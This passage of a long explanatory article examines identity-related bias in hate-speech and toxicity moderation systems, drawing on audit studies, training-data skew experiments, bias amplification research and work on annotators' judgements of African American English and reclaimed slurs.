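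That last result depends on how the services treat the word "white". Averaged over the five services, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, "Being Black is fun" 0.31 and "Being Asian is fun" 0.21. If "white" itself raises scores, bias against Black people will look smaller in a comparison with white people than in one with Asian people. Such an effect would also fit the high values for white people that Proebsting and colleagues found. Claude, which *Lost in Moderation* did not test, had a value of 5.15 for white people on the template sentences. A sentence that celebrates being white can resemble a white supremacist slogan, so Claude's value may reflect a real difference in how people use such sentences.

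Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's endpoint the least biased in the swapping experiment, whereas Proebsting and colleagues gave it a suppression value of 3.59 for LGBT people on templates from the same source. These findings can both be right because the 3.59 comes from only 79 false positives among roughly 7,500 acceptable sentences, an error rate of about 1%. OpenAI almost never flagged acceptable templates about anyone else, so a small absolute difference became a large ratio.

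To investigate the causes of the errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, which hides words and measures how the score changes. They then classified about 2,000 errors by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's sampled false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Other false positives came from counter-speech, in which someone quotes or criticises hate speech to oppose it. The two coders disagreed with some of the reference labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful.

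### The same hostile remark about different targets

Researchers can also use matched pairs to test how well a filter protects different groups, by changing only the target of a hostile remark. David Rozado, a research scientist then at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, used this method on OpenAI's filter in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the results in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023).

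Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates and a long list of groups, producing thousands of derogatory statements. OpenAI's filter often marked a statement about one group as hateful but not the same statement about another. It flagged negative comments about women much more often than those about men, and comments about liberals and Democrats more often than those about conservatives and Republicans. White people were also among the less protected groups, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’ That Targets Whites, Republicans*. Other adjective lists and templates gave similar results.

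Rozado concluded that the filter tended to protect groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged, but he reported exceptions. The filter gave little protection to elderly people, poor people or people with little education, and it protected liberals, who are not usually thought of as a disadvantaged group.

A written policy could account for some of these disparities. Hate speech rules commonly protect people on the basis of sex, race or religion but not income or education, so a filter that follows them should ignore many insults to the poor. But a rule about sex would normally cover both men and women, and a rule about political affiliation would cover both parties, so the gaps within those pairs need another explanation. The filter may, for example, have been trained on far more abuse that begins "women are" than "men are". Rozado's test could not distinguish this from a deliberate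 choice by OpenAI or a preference among its annotators.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used the same basic design on a much larger scale, to compare vendors rather than to check Rozado's ranking. They built 958,500 hostile sentences by combining "all" or "some" with 125 groups, 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or harm. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. The seven systems tested were a newer version of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Mistral's moderation endpoint, Perspective, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

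On average, the systems gave the highest scores to attacks based on sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77). Attacks based on education averaged 0.56, and attacks on interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.50. The seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

Raw scores exaggerate the disagreement, because a score of 0.6 does not mean the same thing in every system. Mistral's endpoint appears to flag text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. The gap between two groups *within* one system is more informative. The published averages for Christians and for "woke people" allow this comparison for six of the seven:

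| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Mistral endpoint | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint distinguishes sharply between a religious group and a political one, as a policy based on protected characteristics would require, while Mistral's barely does. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, shows a gap less than a third as large as the endpoint's.

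Fasching and Lelkes asked each general-purpose model for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, then estimated the score at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes". That score varied between groups, and for some slurs, Claude and GPT-4o answered "yes" at almost any score. A platform that used the verdicts would therefore get different disparities from one that applied its own threshold to the scores.

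The systems disagreed most clearly about positively worded sentences. When a friendly sentence contained a slur for Black people, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's endpoint scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Mistral's endpoint seems to react to the group's name and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence. Flagging every slur silences people who have reclaimed one, as Chance and Chang found with Llama Guard, and judging by tone can miss a slur or praise for a hate group.

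Fasching and Lelkes did not have people rate the hostile sentences, so their results show where systems disagree but not which system is right. They have begun comparing the models' results with human judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The sentences are also artificial, and Mistral Large often refused to score those containing slurs.

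These tests change who or what a text is about. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead changed cues to the speaker's ethnicity. This flipped some language models' classifications of whether a text was hateful, at rates that varied by ethnicity. Larger models' classifications flipped less often.

### Removals on real platforms

An audit tests a service on a fixed set of texts, but a user's post may also pass through other detectors, human reviewers and appeals. Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose which models they use. Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that these platforms are "highly likely" to be using or seriously considering systems like those he tested.

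Researchers can study actual enforcement by asking users about it. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) found that these three groups reported more removals than other participants. Conservatives described losing posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful or misleading, including posts about Covid-19. Transgender participants often lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms had classed as adult content, as well as posts about transgender or queer issues and criticism of dominant groups. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice.

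Removal rates have the same weakness as flag rates, because they depend on how often a group's posts break the rules as well as on the platform's errors. A survey that counts only removals therefore cannot separate the two. Suppose a platform catches 80% of violations. It would remove about 8.5% of a group's posts if 10% of them broke the rules and it wrongly removed 0.5% of the acceptable ones, but also if 2% broke the rules and it wrongly removed 7% of the acceptable ones.

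Haimson and colleagues counted removals and also examined what participants said about the removed posts. They concluded that posts removed from conservative participants were often harmful and broke the rules, while those removed from transgender and Black participants were often acceptable or borderline posts about their identities. This is evidence of a difference in error rates, but it relies on participants' accounts. People may not remember a post accurately or know which rule it broke, and they have reason to describe it favourably. Many also cannot tell whether software or a human moderator made the decision.

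*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended at more than four times the rate of accounts that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have produced a gap in the same direction. The gap in suspensions is not enough to show that Twitter applied its rules unevenly, though the study does not rule that out.

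Companies hold better evidence because they can review their own removals. In October 2021, Politico reported that, according to internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This most plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes (a precision of 23%), not that Facebook deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The system was very unreliable, but measuring a disparity would require the same figure for another language.

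The consultancy BSR compared Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content in a 2022 report for the company on its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. It found more over-enforcement of Arabic content and more under-enforcement of Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. This gap would have led to unequal enforcement even if the Arabic classifier had learned no bias.

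### Which disparities recur across vendors

The most general weakness is a failure to catch implicit hostility, which all five services in *Lost in Moderation* shared. Hartmann and colleagues attribute it to too few implicit examples in training data. This failure becomes an identity-based disparity when abuse of one group is more often indirect than abuse of another.

Higher scores for words about LGBTQ people also recur, but not in every system. Hartmann and colleagues found them in all five services they tested. On Proebsting and colleagues' templates, the values for LGBT people were 3.60 for Perspective, 3.59 for OpenAI's endpoint and 1.16 for Google, but 0.89 for Llama Guard and 0.70 for Claude. The first three systems are products built as moderation classifiers, and the last two are language models given a written policy in the prompt. All of these systems probably learned from large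 amounts of web text, so the contrast may mean that labelled moderation examples matter more here than pretraining. The evidence is weak, because Llama Guard also learned from labelled examples and over-flagged real comments about LGBT people.

Other disparities depend on the vendor. On the same templates, Claude's highest value was for white people and Llama Guard's was for non-white people. Google's broad list of categories explains much of its over-flagging of religious text, and the different reactions to slurs in friendly sentences seem to come from different rules or tuning. Differences between vendors could still come from pretraining, because their base models learned from different corpora. Vendors may also use the same public moderation datasets or give annotators similar instructions, so a disparity they share need not come from pretraining.

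## Identity terms that appear mostly in abusive examples

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse when most of the training comments that mention the group attack it, even if annotators label every comment correctly.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 300 of the abusive comments (3%) and 450 of the acceptable ones (0.5%). Dividing 3% by 0.5% gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds that a randomly chosen comment is abusive are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If the comment contains the word, the odds are 6 times higher, or 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Counting gives the same answer, since 300 of the 750 comments with the word are abusive.

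If all you know about a comment is that it contains "gay", 40% is the right estimate of the chance that it is abusive. This evidence can cause errors when a classifier combines it with the rest of the comment. For example, suppose the post is "As a gay man I'm sick of this app," where "sick" is twice as common in abusive comments as in acceptable ones and the other words carry no information. A classifier that treats each word as independent evidence would score the post at 18% without "gay" (odds of 2 to 9) and 57% with it (12 to 9). A platform with a threshold of 50% would flag only the version that mentions being gay.

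Adding acceptable comments that contain "gay" removes the effect without changing any existing labels. Adding *x* of them raises the share of acceptable comments containing the word to (450 + *x*)/(90,000 + *x*), which reaches 3% when *x* is about 2,320. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the post's score falls back to about 18%.

Some of this skew arises because abusers name the groups they attack, but the way researchers collect examples can add to it. Harmful posts make up at most 3% of tweets, according to the survey by Garg and colleagues, so labelling a random sample yields few abusive examples for the money. Many researchers instead search for slurs and for topics that attract hostility. These searches are likely to return few everyday conversations in which people mention their own religion or sexuality. In one experiment reported in the survey, however, the source of the text affected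 dataset quality more than the sampling strategy did.

### The rebalancing experiment

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained a classifier on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The 0.5% includes the toxic comments, so the gap between toxic and non-toxic comments was even wider than in the invented example. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

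"Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. "Black" and "white" were only slightly more common, and "heterosexual" was slightly less common. The figures for rare words are unreliable, since "heterosexual" appeared in just 0.02% of toxic comments, which is two or three comments.

To measure the effect on the classifier, the researchers put 51 identity terms into templates to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them openly toxic.

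They then trained three versions of the classifier, ten times each to allow for chance differences between training runs. The baseline used only the original comments. The second version added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms with the most skewed counts, and the third, a control, added the same number of randomly chosen article passages. The researchers assumed that article text was non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. They also balanced the terms separately at each comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and this type of classifier is sensitive to length.

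| | Baseline | Random passages added | Identity-term passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Differences in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The last two rows add up the absolute gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate, so a lower number means more equal treatment. The targeted passages reduced the total gap in false positive rates by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased it.

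This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause. All three versions had the same design, original comments and labels. The control shows that adding more text, even encyclopaedic text, was not enough to produce the improvement. At least part of the disparity must therefore have come from the contexts in which the labelled data mentioned each group. Annotators' mistakes cannot explain the part that disappeared, because their labels did not change.

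More than two-thirds of the differences remained. One possible reason is that an encyclopaedia rarely contains sentences like "I'm gay, ask me anything", so the classifier could not learn much about conversation from the added passages. Wrong or contested labels may account for some of the rest. The classifier was also a convolutional neural network, much simpler than today's language models, and the experiment cannot show what associations a pretrained model would already have.

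Jigsaw's later version of Perspective greatly reduced the problem, as Borkan and colleagues reported, but some of it persisted. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective to score text written by a language model. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the outputs flagged for scoring above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all outputs. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. When the language model was trained only on text that passed a strict toxicity filter, "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged outputs. The filter had probably removed much of the plainly toxic material, leaving mistakes about identity terms as a larger share of the flags.

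### Where word counts fall short

Hiding identity terms from the classifier to solve this problem would also remove information it needs to identify some abuse. "I hate all gay people" would become "I hate all people", and the classifier could no longer tell whether the comment attacks a protected group.

Rebalancing carries a milder version of this risk. If 40% of the comments containing a word on a real forum are abusive, a classifier that gives the word no weight will score some ambiguous attacks too low. Dixon and colleagues did not find this problem in their tests, where differences in false negative rates also fell. However, the toxic templates were blunt, and a classifier could recognise most of them from other words.

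Adding examples can make the bias worse if they teach the wrong contrast. Some developers train on pairs in which an annotator has edited a hateful post as little as possible to make it acceptable. If the annotator turns "I hate immigrants" into "I hate Mondays", the only difference is the name of the group, so the classifier learns to rely on that name. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) tested models trained on edited examples and found that one had the highest false positive rate for hate speech on harmless posts with identity terms.

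Models that read each word in context should in principle be able to separate an insult from a self-description. Yet *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier research in which a classifier built on BERT gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them. Dixon and colleagues explain that this can happen when the training data contains too few harmless examples, because the model can then fit the data without learning the distinction. In the invented dataset, a classifier that wrongly flagged all 450 acceptable comments containing "gay" would lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

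Counting identity terms also misses associations with whole subjects. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, includes a sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents both very hard and freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. The sentence names no group, so a developer who balanced the data for a list of identity terms would not have corrected for that association.

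*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no slur, insult or other offensive term. To study the models' associations, the researchers asked three models to imagine who had written short comments without offensive terms, and in what situation. The scenes imagined for comments that a model had wrongly flagged leaned more towards debate, conspiracy and politics than those for comments it had correctly accepted. An imagined scene does not reveal how a model reached its decision, so the researchers also put topical phrases in front of comments. This changed the false positive rate, which is better evidence that the subject itself affects the decision.

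### Identity terms in current systems

If a general-purpose model over-flags a group's name without having learned from labelled moderation examples, the skew in a moderation dataset cannot be the direct cause. Larger models do seem to make fewer such mistakes. Among the eleven that Wang and colleagues compared, larger models tended to have lower false positive rates than their smaller variants. But GPT-4 Turbo's remaining errors were more strongly associated with particular topics than those of two weaker models.

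Older types of classifier still wrongly flag texts containing the word "gay". *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors and found that all but one produced many false positives for gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The researchers suggest that the detectors learned from forums where "gay" was an insult. But the problem did not appear when they reran the analysis on the original study's results, and they concluded that their choice of thresholds was responsible. Both explanations could be partly right, because a learned association may raise the scores of harmless texts, while the threshold determines how many of them the detector flags.

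The same kind of error occurs in models that also read images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku classified a neutral meme containing the word "Jewish" as hateful, citing derogatory language that the meme did not contain. The study attributes the error to safety training that made the models overreact to a keyword. That would be an induced bias, but the evidence is one meme and two models' stated reasons, which cannot rule out an association learned in pretraining. Guard models may also rely on individual words to some extent, since *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that their verdicts correlate with a word blocklist.

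The categories that moderation services assign to wrongly flagged text fit the skewed-context explanation fairly well. Proebsting and colleagues found that services tended to flag acceptable text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent, and text about both LGBT and straight people as sexual. Each error matches a context in which such words often appear online. But the models could have learned these associations from either labelled examples or pretraining text.

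Differences in how often identity terms appear in abusive comments could also lead to missed abuse. A word that is equally common in abusive and acceptable comments has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the score of an attack on the group it names. "Women" may be closer to this than "gay", because people use it in many ordinary sentences. This might help explain why, in Wang and Song's study, Hy4 missed more hateful statements about women than identical ones about other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where this happened, Hy4's explanation described the attack on women as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, so a missing rule does not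 fully explain the gap. Wang and Song did not examine any training data, so the link to word frequency remains a guess.

### How a model can exceed the skew in its data

Applying a threshold can make a trained model treat groups more unequally than its training data does. In the invented dataset, 40% of comments with "gay" are abusive, compared with about 10% of the others. If a classifier could see only whether the word was present, a threshold of 0.3 would make it flag every comment with "gay" and none of the rest. The gap of about 30 percentage points in the data would become 100 points in the decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag nothing, so there would be no gap.

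*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a similar example with images that could equally well show a nurse or a doctor. If two-thirds of them show nurses, the most accurate strategy is to answer "nurse" every time. A model that instead answered at random in the same proportions as the data would preserve the two-thirds ratio but be less accurate.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, observed this kind of amplification in models that describe images. Women were the cooks in about two-thirds of the training images of cooking, but in 84% of the model's predictions. Cooking was an extreme case; across all activities, the skew grew by an average of five percentage points. The researchers then constrained the predictions as a whole to stay close to the training data's gender ratios. This cut the average amplification across activities by 40.5% without retraining the model.

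Small errors in labels can also grow when a model is trained on them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers output "more sad" 65% of the time. The same network showed no such bias when trained on correct labels.

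In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when models amplify bias in their training data. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, and controlled how often each group appeared with each label. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the correct label. The same is often true in moderation, where spotting the word "Muslim" is much easier than deciding whether a sentence about Muslims is hostile.

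Bias amplification also depended on the number of parameters. Small and very large models amplified the bias strongly, and those in between amplified it least. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models rely on the easiest clue, while large ones can learn the right features but still use group membership to become more confident. Since the images and groups were artificial, the best size for a text classifier could be quite different.

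Developers also shrink finished models so that they need fewer computing resources, either by pruning (removing weights) or by quantization (storing weights less precisely). In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of the weights from a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by about 50% for men, from a low base of 0.9%, compared with 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, and the researchers conclude that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare cases. The rate of missed blonds rose more for women than for men, which fits that conclusion less well. These results may not carry over to moderation classifiers, but a platform that audits a full-sized model and then deploys a compressed one could miss a new disparity.

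Such findings support Hooker's argument in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that developers should examine their design choices as well as their data. Accuracy for groups with few examples can depend on how long a model is trained and whether it uses differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker thinks a data fix requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them. Dixon and colleagues only partly met the first requirement, by drawing up their list of 51 terms by hand.

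Training data still matters under Hooker's argument. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when group and label were unrelated in the training set, so in their experiments the learning algorithm only enlarged an existing skew. The size of a classifier's disparity is therefore a poor guide to the size of the skew in its training data.

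## Who labels the examples and how dialect is judged

Dixon and colleagues reduced a disparity without changing any labels. In other cases, the labels cause the disparity because annotators mark harmless posts by one group as abusive more often than harmless posts by another.

Much of the research on this problem concerns dialect. In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. An annotator who doesn't know the construction may also mistake it for a vulgar insult and label the post offensive.

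### Five sets of labelled tweets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was limited to one dataset. They trained a separate classifier on each of five published sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly write in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly write in white-aligned English, according to Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model.

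Later research relies heavily on two of the five sets, the Davidson (2017) and Founta (2018) datasets, both labelled by crowdworkers.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | AAE tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (16,849 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (6,909) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
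| Researchers (20,360) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, Davidson dataset (24,783) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowdworkers, Founta dataset (91,951) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The activists' labels also produced a gap, so their knowledge of discrimination did not prevent it. Pretraining cannot explain any of these gaps, because the classifiers only counted words and short phrases. The researchers left out pretrained word representations in case they introduced biases of their own. Labelled examples alone can therefore produce a dialect disparity.

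Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so these flag rates don't show how often the classifiers were wrong. AAE tweets contained the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a" 15 times as often as white-aligned ones, which could account for part of the difference in flag rates. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 58% of these AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones.

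The researchers concluded that some racial bias remains even among tweets that share a keyword. The two classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels are weak evidence for this, because they gave nearly every tweet containing the word a negative label regardless of dialect, and differed mainly in which label they chose. The classifier trained on the 16,849 tweets is stronger evidence, because it labelled 14.7% of the AAE tweets containing the word as sexist, compared with 10.0% of the white-aligned ones.

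### What annotators know about the author

Sap and colleagues measured the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE and the label annotators gave it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset. It was much weaker for the hate speech labels, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta.

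They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. With the Founta dataset, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The disparity also appeared in tweets from outside the training data. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the Davidson classifier's average predicted probability that a tweet was offensive was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

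The correlations have at least three possible explanations, and more than one could easily be true. Annotators may misjudge harmless AAE, the AAE tweets in these datasets may really be more abusive, or the way researchers collected the tweets may have created the link. Both datasets drew on a list of hate speech terms, and Davidson and colleagues point out that some of those terms are common in AAE, so searching for them brings in many AAE tweets that contain words annotators tend to mark as offensive. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that annotators had labelled 84% of the AAE tweets in the Founta dataset as toxic, compared with 26% of those in standard English.

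To isolate the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues kept the tweets the same and varied what annotators were told. They collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, which they were told to treat as a clue to the author's race. The third group's instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race.

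| AAE tweets that annotators rated as | Control | Dialect shown | Likely race considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations. Every group rated the same tweets, so the tweets' wording, the amount of real abuse in them and how they were collected cannot explain the difference. Part of the link between AAE and offensiveness must therefore come from how annotators read a tweet when they have no information about its author.

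The experiment has weaknesses. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Some workers may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced rather than because they understood the tweets better. There is no independent standard for which ratings were right. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they did not directly test whether labels from better-informed annotators produce a fairer classifier.

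### Annotators' attitudes and stereotypes

Labels may depend on which annotators a project hires. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate five anti-Black posts, five harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and five posts that contained swearing. They also asked the participants about their politics and beliefs, using questions that included a scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

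People who scored high on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports these two findings side by side, but racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. Annotators' attitudes are therefore a much better explanation for missed abuse of Black people than for over-flagging of AAE.

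Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which mixed AAE with swearing or slurs. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but annotators' race again made no significant difference. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore reduce over-flagging less than explaining the dialect to all annotators would.

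In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked whether annotators' stereotypes also end up in classifiers. They had 857 Americans rate eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence on an eight-point scale, and then label 56 posts about those groups. Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave it, so groups they considered less competent received slightly less protection.

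The researchers then trained a BERT-based classifier on 27,665 posts labelled by trained annotators. It produced more false positives and missed more hate speech in posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. This time, the researchers estimated stereotypes from how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence in word representations trained on Wikipedia, rather than by asking the annotators. BERT could have picked up the same associations from the large body of text it was pretrained on, so the correlation is equally consistent with biased labels and biased pretraining.

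### Reclaimed slurs, with and without the author's identity

Reclaimed slurs are the clearest case of an author's identity changing how people judge the same words. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted various LGBTQ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators (people whose gender identity falls outside social norms) judged the resulting texts twice. They rated 15.5% as harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not.

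The researchers then tested Perspective, another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). On posts by assumed members of the group, precision never exceeded 40%. When GPT-3.5 had no information about the author, its precision was 18%, close to what a model would achieve by flagging every post. The models did even worse on posts whose wording made the author's membership clear, such as those calling the group "us".

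Sap and colleagues' annotators changed their ratings when they learned about the author, but telling Llama 2 that the author belonged to the group only moved its precision from 19% to 18%. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised precision to 40%. The templates came from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts.

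Most of the systems described so far are out of date, but Wang and Song's results for GLM-5.3-Flash showed that reclaimed slurs still cause false positives in newer models. Older classifiers also remain in use. *How AI Fails* tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

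Chance and Chang compared moderation systems with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The two kinds performed similarly, although Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better because training a model narrowly for moderation might make it less sensitive to context. None of the models reliably agreed with community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Defining reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

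If labelled moderation examples were the only cause of the bias, general-purpose models should have had a clear advantage. They did not, but this does not show that the bias comes from pretraining, because instruction and preference tuning may have taught these models to avoid slurs in any context. Tests built around slurs also do not show how current models treat AAE that contains no slurs.

### When annotators disagree about values

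So far, a label that penalises AAE or a reclaimed slur has counted as a mistake. One objection is that some of these labels express values. An annotator who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and more information would correct the error. Another annotator may understand that a Black user is greeting a friend with the n-word and still believe that nobody should use it in public. More information would not change that judgement. If such posts have no correct label, their false positive rate cannot be measured, so it cannot be equalised across groups.

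Most datasets keep only the majority label, which hides such disagreements. Suppose 15 people rate the greeting. Four of the five Black annotators accept it, and eight of the other ten reject it. The majority label is "abusive", by nine votes to six, and a classifier trained on it learns to treat the view of most non-Black annotators as correct.

Researchers who model annotators separately accept the objection and change what the classifier predicts. Instead of assigning one label, it might predict that 80% of Black annotators and 20% of the others would accept the greeting. The platform then has to decide whose judgment to apply, perhaps giving more weight to the group that uses the word or is targeted by it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues recommend modelling the variation between individual annotators or between people with different identities and beliefs, but their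 results suggest that race would be a poor way to divide annotators for judging how offensive AAE is.

Members of the same community also disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQ and women's communities, who each labelled 100 posts containing a slur aimed at their own group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word (a slur for gay men) and 0.06 for the n-word. An average for "Black annotators" would therefore hide most of the disagreement about the n-word. Predicting each person's judgment avoids this but requires many labels from every annotator.

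Clearer instructions would probably settle some of this disagreement, which may not all be about values. Dorn and colleagues' annotators worked from a detailed definition of harm and agreed on 83% of posts when they assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, whereas Chance and colleagues deliberately gave no training. The comparison is only suggestive, because the slurs and the communities also differed.

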